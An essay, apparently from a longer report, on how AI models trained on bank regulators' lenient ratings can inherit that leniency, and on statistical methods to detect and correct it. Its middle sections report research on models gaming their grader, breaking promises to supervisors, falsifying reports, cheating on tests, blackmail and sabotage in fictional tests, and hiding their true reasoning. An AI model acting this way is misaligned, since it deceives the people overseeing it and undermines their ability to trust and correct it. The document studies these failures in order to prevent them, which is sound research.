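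The effect largely disappeared when the two models did not start from the same original, so the experiment does not suggest that human examiners' files carry such hidden signals. The effect could matter to an agency that has one model rewrite confidential files or invent practice cases and then trains another model on them. If the first model had learned leniency and both came from the same original, the second might learn it too, even if every rating were deleted from the rewritten files. But the traits in the experiment were strong and deliberately induced, and a bias of a third of a grade might be too weak to pass on.

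### Siding with the grader

A model trained by trial and error can learn to aim for whatever its grader scores highly instead of what its developers want. The two goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader in order to tell the two goals apart. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, none of which had received safety training.

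They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the "grader gap" as, in effect,

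gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the leadership opposes it) − (rate when the leadership favours it and the grader opposes it).

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
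|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, possibly because any discussion of honesty had some effect. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, and the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

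To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for reward. The cheating model's gap on one coding habit was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model changed much less, but its makers also judged that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The documents were fictional and the o3 versions were not finished products, so these figures do not measure how often models in public use behave this way.

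An agency could produce the same conflict by training a model with a reward model fitted to old ratings. The handbook might call for a 3 in a case where the reward model scores a 2 more highly. A model that had learned to give whatever rating its grader scores highest would give the 2, even if it could quote the handbook correctly. It could also become strict during an audit if it inferred that the auditors rewarded strictness.

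This could happen only if the agency trained the model by trial and error rather than by imitation alone, and did enough of it for the model to learn what the grader rewards. The leniency would also have to be predictable, which shared leniency usually is. It need not be large, since even a difference of 0.2 between two scores consistently favours one letter. The model could write the same plausible explanations that examiners used to write, which would make the behaviour harder to notice.

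Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Engineers might eventually use it to find out whether training on regulators' past decisions would make a model more lenient. For now, one partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the instructions ask for the flawed behaviour, so that it is less likely to repeat it in other situations. According to Højmark and colleagues, this can reduce the harm from training that rewards cheating, but the model may still learn something undesirable. With old bank files, engineers could instruct the model to rate each bank as the agency did under its relief policy at the time, but they would have to know which files the policy had affected.

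### Training on principles instead of decisions

The strongest evidence for correction comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several sets of training data intended to stop older models from doing harm in three fictional situations. In these, a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal.

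| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Harmful actions in the three tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI not giving in to similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of advice to people with ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
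| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The first set contained only correct behaviour and helped little. Most of the improvement came from adding the reasons. The advice put a person rather than the AI in the difficult position, yet it worked as well as the best of the other sets with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also led to better behaviour in a broader set of tests. Training on imitations of the three situations did much less for behaviour outside them.

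Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the training examples with the reward model that Anthropic used to score answers in its ordinary training. This worked even worse than the first set of examples, probably because the reward model was not good at recognizing right conduct in these situations. For the same reason, a reward model trained on lenient ratings would be bad at selecting which bank files to keep for training.

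A regulator could copy this approach by training a model on its handbook and on worked explanations of the rules, instead of on past ratings. That requires a sound set of principles. Anthropic had written down how it wanted Claude to behave, but Machado says supervision has no well-defined target. The rules themselves can also be lenient, as the Bank Board's treatment of goodwill was.

Someone must also apply the principles correctly when preparing the training data. Most of the benefit of the advice came from the final rewrite, which Claude did with the relevant principles in view. Applying principles correctly may be easier with blackmail, which most people and models recognise as wrong, than with a bank whose rating falls between a 2 and a 3. If the model doing the rewriting had learned to be lenient, it could turn a firm answer into a mild one and cite the handbook to justify the change.

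Training a model on regulators' explanations carries a related risk. If a model learns good conduct better from reasons than from bare examples, it may learn forbearance better from reasons too. A model might learn from the examiners' reasons for Washington Mutual's 2 rating that current profits excuse weak lending standards, and apply that idea to types of bank missing from the archive. This is an inference, because Kutasov and colleagues tested only good reasons.

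Labelling regulators' old reasons as mistaken may not stop a model from adopting them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave language models scientific reports about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models' answers showed loss aversion even when the text described it as a bias, and showed more of it when the reported bias was stronger. The models read these reports in their instructions and did not train on them, but an agency that shows a model past cases labelled "forbearance" could get a similar result.

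### How far the lessons carry

Principles seem to affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of principles before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which principles the earlier documents described. Perhaps a model trained first on the handbook would also learn better lessons from old ratings. But the examples in that experiment could fit either set of principles, while lenient ratings contradict the handbook, and the model would have to retain the handbook's principles despite training on thousands of them.

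Other results suggest that they might not. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related tests, but these effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the model had read about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training, but the two studies used different models, documents and tests. The later training in Kutasov and colleagues' study was also aimed at making the model harmless, whereas a regulator's later training on lenient files would work against the handbook.

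Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which measured success mainly in three situations and says it cannot rule out failures elsewhere. A model might therefore apply the handbook strictly to small banks like those in its training examples but remain lenient with a large bank that has an unusual business.

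A model's explanations may not reveal why it gave a lenient rating. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could reach a lenient rating for one reason and give a more respectable reason in its report, as examiners have sometimes done.

Engineers can do more about a flaw they can measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) reported that Claude had trained other models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. Claude found a fix for each that improved scores on public tests without making the models less capable. Bank supervision appears to have no comparable public test for leniency. Building one would take bank files with trustworthy ratings, including files on large banks and files that contain the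 kinds of excuse examiners accept.

Even then, good principles cannot supply facts that the files leave out, such as a signed contract for new capital that justifies a 2.

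## Detecting and correcting inherited leniency: the methods compared

No single check would have found the leniency in every archive, because it sat in different places.

| Where the leniency sits | Examples | Check that could find it | Check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Thrifts' goodwill, Indian loans reported as sound | Revaluing assets or re-inspecting loans | Comparing reported capital with legal thresholds |
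| Decisions on which examiners differ | State and federal bank ratings, Chicago restaurant inspections | Comparing examiners at the same firms | Measuring a model's agreement with the pooled record |
| Decisions on which examiners agree | Washington Mutual's ratings of 2 | Comparing ratings with written findings, or re-inspection by outsiders | Comparing examiners with one another |
| Unequal treatment | Patent examiners' future employers, St George's applicants | Comparing an examiner's decisions across firms, or changing one detail of a file | Appeals, which come only from people the institution refused |
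| Choice of cases | US tax audits | Auditing at random | Auditing more cases chosen in the usual way |
| The standard itself | The 1982 goodwill rule | An outside yardstick, such as later losses | Re-inspection under the same rule |

### Re-examining a sample

An invented archive shows how much these methods can recover. It holds 1,000 examinations, half at large banks and half at small ones, with 100 unsound banks in each half. Examiners flagged all 100 unsound small banks, only 20 of the 100 unsound large ones, and no sound banks. The record therefore shows 120 unsound banks instead of 200, a miss rate of 40%.

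If the agency re-examines 100 randomly chosen files, it should find about 20 unsound banks, including eight that the examiners missed. That gives the correct miss rate of 40%, but with only 20 unsound banks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22% to 61%.

If the flags are reliable, the agency can save effort by re-examining only banks that passed. A random 100 of these 880 banks should include about nine unsound ones, and the interval narrows to about 26% to 54%. A pilot can show whether this shortcut is safe. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a pilot audit of 350 records that a language model had labelled. Missed cases accounted for about 91% of the bias, so the recommended next step was to check more unflagged records. Under a different labelling rule, missed cases accounted for about half, with a very wide interval, and the recommendation was to check both flagged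 and unflagged records.

The agency can also concentrate on the banks it suspects. Suppose it re-examines 90 of the 480 large banks that passed and 10 of the 400 small ones. It should find about 15 unsound banks, all of them large. Applying that 15% rate to all 880 banks would give 132 missed banks, when the true number is 80. To correct this, the agency weights each file by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each large bank in the sample then represents 480/90, or about 5.3 banks, and each small one represents 40, so the 15 unsound banks represent 80. If examiners missed no unsound small banks, the interval for the overall miss rate is now about 29% to 51%.

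The drawback is that ten files provide little information about small banks. A single unsound bank among them would count as 40 unsound banks and raise the estimated miss rate to 50%. Heavier sampling helps most with rare groups. If 50 of the 1,000 banks had political ties, a random sample of 100 would include only about five of them, and the agency might do better to re-examine all 50.

The weights are needed to avoid bias. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, studied language models that score customer-service records while people check some of the scores. They prove that if reviewers check mainly the doubtful cases and then treat them as typical, the estimate can stay biased however many cases they check. In simulations with the right weights, concentrating checks where the scores were least reliable cut total costs by about half compared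 with spreading them evenly. To calculate the weights, the agency must record each file's chance of selection, and no file's chance can be zero.

Re-examiners make mistakes too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes sending a random part of the re-examined files to a more expert reviewer. The expert's decisions correct the ordinary reviewers' labels, which then correct the estimates for the whole archive. When the ordinary labels were informative, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone.

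The method requires the expert to review some files on which reviewers agree, as well as those on which they disagree. A leniency that all reviewers share would be in the files on which they agree. For subjective judgments, Chew and Williams define the truth as whatever the expert procedure would decide, even if that decision is lenient.

### Reweighting the record

Re-examination is slow, so an engineer may prefer to correct for bias in the labels by making an assumption about it. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assume that the decision-makers stayed as close to the truth as their bias allowed. In the simplest case, the bias then divides the odds of a flag by the same number for every file in the favoured group. An engineer can reverse this by giving that group's flagged files more weight in training. This leaves the labels unchanged,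 which may matter legally, because Jiang and Nachum warn that training on altered labels could count as using falsified data.

Jiang and Nachum tested reweighting on images of handwritten digits after changing 20% of the training labels to "2". A model trained on these labels was right 88% of the time. Reweighting raised this to 96%, close to the 98% of a model trained on the true labels. But they gave the method the true share of 2s, which was 10%, and bank supervisors do not know the true share of unsound banks.

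Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, infer the missing figure from a comparison group whose labels are correct. They had job applicants in mind, but the arithmetic works for banks too. If *p* is the true share of unsound banks in both groups, and *v* is the share of unsound banks that examiners missed in the favoured group, each flagged file in that group should count as

*Z* = [1 − *p*(1 − *v*)] / [(1 − *v*)(1 − *p*)]

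files. In the invented archive, *p* is 0.2 and *v* is 0.8, so *Z* is 0.96/0.16, or 6. The 20 flagged large banks then count as 120 against the 480 that passed, which gives the same 20% rate as at small banks.

To see how a model would use this weight, suppose that each half contains 100 banks with weak accounts, 90 of them unsound, and 400 with strong accounts, 10 of them unsound. Examiners flagged a fifth of the unsound large banks with weak accounts and the same share of those with strong accounts.

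| Large banks | Weak accounts | Strong accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 100 | 400 |
| Truly unsound | 90% | 2.5% |
| Flagged in the record | 18% | 0.5% |
| Model's prediction with a weight of 6 | 57% | 3% |
| Model's prediction with a weight of 13.4 | 75% | 6% |

Without weights, a model that chooses the likelier decision never flags a large bank. With a weight of 6, it flags the 100 large banks with weak accounts, as a model trained on the true labels would. Jiang and Nachum's procedure repeatedly trains the model, compares the two groups' predicted rates and adjusts the weight. Here it would stop at a weight of about 13.4, when the average prediction for large banks reaches 20%. Neither weight recovers the true probabilities, because these examiners missed a fixed share of the unsound banks instead of dividing the odds by a fixed number. An agency that used either model's predictions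 to set insurance premiums would still charge large banks with weak accounts too little.

Blum and Stangl also show that a constraint can sometimes achieve the same result without a weight. The engineer requires the model to catch the same share of the banks recorded as unsound in each half. "Flag every bank with weak accounts" meets this requirement, since it catches 90 of 100 at small banks and 18 of 20 at large ones. Flagging no banks also meets it, but disagrees with the record 120 times, compared with 104 for the first rule. Training therefore chooses the first rule, which is the correct one.

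The margin is small. If only 80 of the 100 banks with weak accounts in each half were unsound, the right rule would disagree with the record 128 times, and training would produce a rule that flags nobody. Blum and Stangl's proof therefore requires accounts that predict soundness well enough and a large enough correctly labelled group. It also requires that the two groups have equal shares of unsound banks and that examiners miss unsound banks at random. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and model, provided the best rule is fair and robust.

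### When the assumed bias is wrong

Now suppose that large banks really are safer, perhaps because their parent companies have guaranteed their losses. Only 20 of the 500 are unsound, and examiners flagged all 20. The record is identical to the earlier one, but the weight of 6 makes the model flag 100 large banks, 82 of which are sound.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction with an example about loans to men and women, in which either repayment rates really differ or only the recorded rates are wrong. Only two of the corrections tested worked when the records were wrong, so an engineer needs to know which situation applies before choosing a method.

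The agency can settle that question by re-examining banks, but not by reweighting. In a sample of 90 large banks that passed, it would find about 15 unsound ones if the examiners had been lenient and none if they had been right. A sample of 90 would still leave a lot of doubt about the weight, which could be anywhere from about 4 to about 10. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) suggests setting the size of the assumed bias either from expert knowledge or from a small set of files with both biased and unbiased labels, which re-examination would provide.

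The method also fails if examiners never flagged a certain kind of weak bank, such as one whose managers had promised to improve, because there would be no flagged files of that kind to give more weight to. And if examiners were lenient with small banks too, the method would raise the rate at which large banks are flagged only to the rate for small banks, which is itself too low.

Reweighting can also fail when files are missing. In an example adapted from Blum and Stangl, 100 of 400 large banks are unsound. The agency has files on all the unsound banks but on only 100 of the 300 sound ones, because it rarely examined banks that looked healthy. Examiners flagged only half of the unsound banks, so the archive shows 50 flags in 200 files. That 25% equals the true share of unsound banks, so reweighting would leave the leniency uncorrected. The constraint can still work in such cases if its other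 conditions hold.

### Adjusting for the examiner

When several people judge the same cases, an engineer can estimate how strict each one is and subtract the difference. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, did this with 2,611 recordings of an AI system that conducts job interviews. Their model of a score is

score = true quality + reviewer's effect + chance.

Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined partway through, the raw scores stopped rising. Adjusting for the difference in strictness showed that quality had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

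The adjustment works only if difficult cases do not go mainly to one reviewer, each reviewer's strictness stays constant, and the reviewers' cases overlap. Bank ratings meet these conditions only partly. The gap in strictness between state and federal examiners widened in downturns, and Tomy notes that the rotation between them stops for troubled banks, so the estimate comes mostly from healthy ones. Zhang and Esposito show that subtracting one number per reviewer leaves bias if the reviewer is stricter about some faults than others. State examiners were most lenient on management, so an engineer would need a separate adjustment for each component of the rating.

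Suppose two teams each examined a random half of the 1,000 banks in the invented archive. One flagged 70 as unsound and the other flagged 50. Raising the more lenient team's rate to match the stricter team's adds 20 flags, for a total of 140. The other 60 unsound banks stay hidden because comparing the teams can't reveal leniency they share.

### Changing one detail of a file

Collier's experiment at St George's was a paired-file test, which checks the finished program instead of the records behind it. For a bank model, an auditor would change only the firm's size, name or political ties. If the auditor takes a small bank with weak accounts from the invented archive and relabels it as large, the uncorrected model's predicted chance that it is unsound falls from 90% to 18%. In the model trained with a weight of 6, the chance falls to 57%, so the decision stays the same but some of the leniency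 remains.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give a formula for what such a test measures. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, deliberately raised men's scores and lowered women's, and trained models on the result. When the bias depends only on the group, the gap between paired files is

gap = gap with unbiased labels + *d* × *c*,

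where *d* is the difference in how the labels favour the two groups. *c* is how far the edit changes the probability, given the information the model uses, that the file belongs to the favoured group. Isley and colleagues changed names, pronouns, titles and other clues, and *c* was 0.91, so the test picked up almost all of the bias.

With bank files, *c* could be much smaller, because a large bank is still recognisably large under a new name. Suppose examiners favour large banks by 0.3 of a grade, and changing the name lowers the probability only from 100% to 90%. The test would then show a gap of 0.03 of a grade, a tenth of the real one.

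The first term in the formula can also mislead, because a gap in the model's scores does not prove that the examiners were lenient. Before Isley and colleagues added any bias, their model scored the male version of an application about 0.6 points lower than the female version, on a scale from 4 to 20. The admissions officers' own scores showed no significant difference between men and women once the researchers adjusted for qualifications. The model probably lacked some relevant facts and used gender as a stand-in for them.

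Some language models favor large companies even before training on regulators' files. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) found this preference in investment decisions, although GPT-4.1 showed almost no preference based on size. An auditor should therefore run the test before and after training on the files, and attribute only the change to them.

Even an edit that should not matter can change a language model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9% of the time. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed 14.1% of the time. An auditor who edits details about a bank needs the same comparison, and should also check whether the answers shift mostly in one direction. Yang and colleagues' method did detect a clear gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from their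 biographies.

The choice of clue also affects the measured bias. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely signals only one trait. A bank's name can suggest its age and region as well as its size. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different clues to the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of the bias. It also cites a replication in hiring, lending and medicine in which none of 36 planned comparisons held up, and in which asking for a rating instead of a ranking mattered about as much as the names did.

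Even a perfect paired-file test detects only unequal treatment. If examiners had missed 40% of the unsound banks among both large and small banks, changing a bank's size in the file would not change the model's output, and the model would pass.

### Hiding the firm's identity

If the test finds a gap, an obvious remedy is to remove the detail that causes it. This works in the invented archive, but only by a narrow margin. A model trained without information on bank size would flag all 200 banks with weak accounts, because 108 of them, just over half, were flagged in the archive.

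Real files contain more clues to the information that was removed. After Isley and colleagues removed the signs of gender from the applications, a model given one man's application and one woman's could still identify which was which about 81% of the time. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) describes removing company names before a language model ranked about 500 large US firms as investments. The figures also had to be put on a relative scale, because market value and industry are enough to identify most of the biggest firms.

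Removing names can also do harm. In *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), removing them brought one model's investment advice closer to an even balance between buying and selling, but pushed two already balanced models towards buying. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of a company that plans to lay off 10,000 people. Without the company's name and the number, a reader cannot tell what the layoffs suggest about the business.

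Isley and colleagues selected relevant details instead of removing suspect ones, an approach that resembles training on principles. They worked with admissions staff to list 396 such details, including courses and work experience, and had a language model score every application on each. Models trained on these scores showed almost no gap between paired files and chose better applicants, as measured by the original scores.

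But this approach fails when the bias favours something on the list of relevant facts. When the researchers added a bonus for economics, business and engineering degrees, the paired files still showed no gap, yet the quality of the chosen applicants fell as the bonus grew. Washington Mutual's examiners had this kind of bias. They gave too much credit for current profits, which would be on any such list for a bank.

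### Who decides what counts as an error

A developer who applies a weight of 6 is in effect claiming that examiners should have flagged 80 more large banks. Critics can fairly object that this replaces the agency's judgment with the developer's. The law gives these decisions to the agency, whose examiners read the loan files and questioned the managers. The developer did neither, and may mistake justified patience for favouritism. In the version of the archive where large banks are in fact safer, the developer's correction would have penalised 82 sound banks.

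Leaving the records uncorrected is also a choice. Examiners in the invented archive flagged 20 unsound large banks, while the uncorrected model flags none. That policy, which no official adopted, results from the engineer's decisions to train on the raw labels and to have the model output the likelier outcome.

The objection is stronger against some corrections than others. When the agency's staff re-examine a file under its own handbook and change the label, the agency is still making the judgment. When an engineer sets a weight based on a belief that large banks fail as often as small ones, the judgment is the engineer's, and the agency should at least approve the belief. Only the agency or the legislature should change the standard itself, for instance by no longer counting goodwill as capital.

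Agreement on the standard may be hard to reach. Isley and colleagues found no consensus on which qualities admissions should reward, and they warn that letting AI draft the criteria could cut short the discussion among the people responsible. Bank supervisors also disagree about how much weight to give a bank's management.

Giving the decision back to the agency does little if the agency is captured, because it could simply approve its old ratings as training labels. An inspector general could instead draw the sample and choose the re-examiners. The agency should also keep the original labels beside the corrected ones, with the reason for each change, so that someone who disagrees with a correction can undo it.
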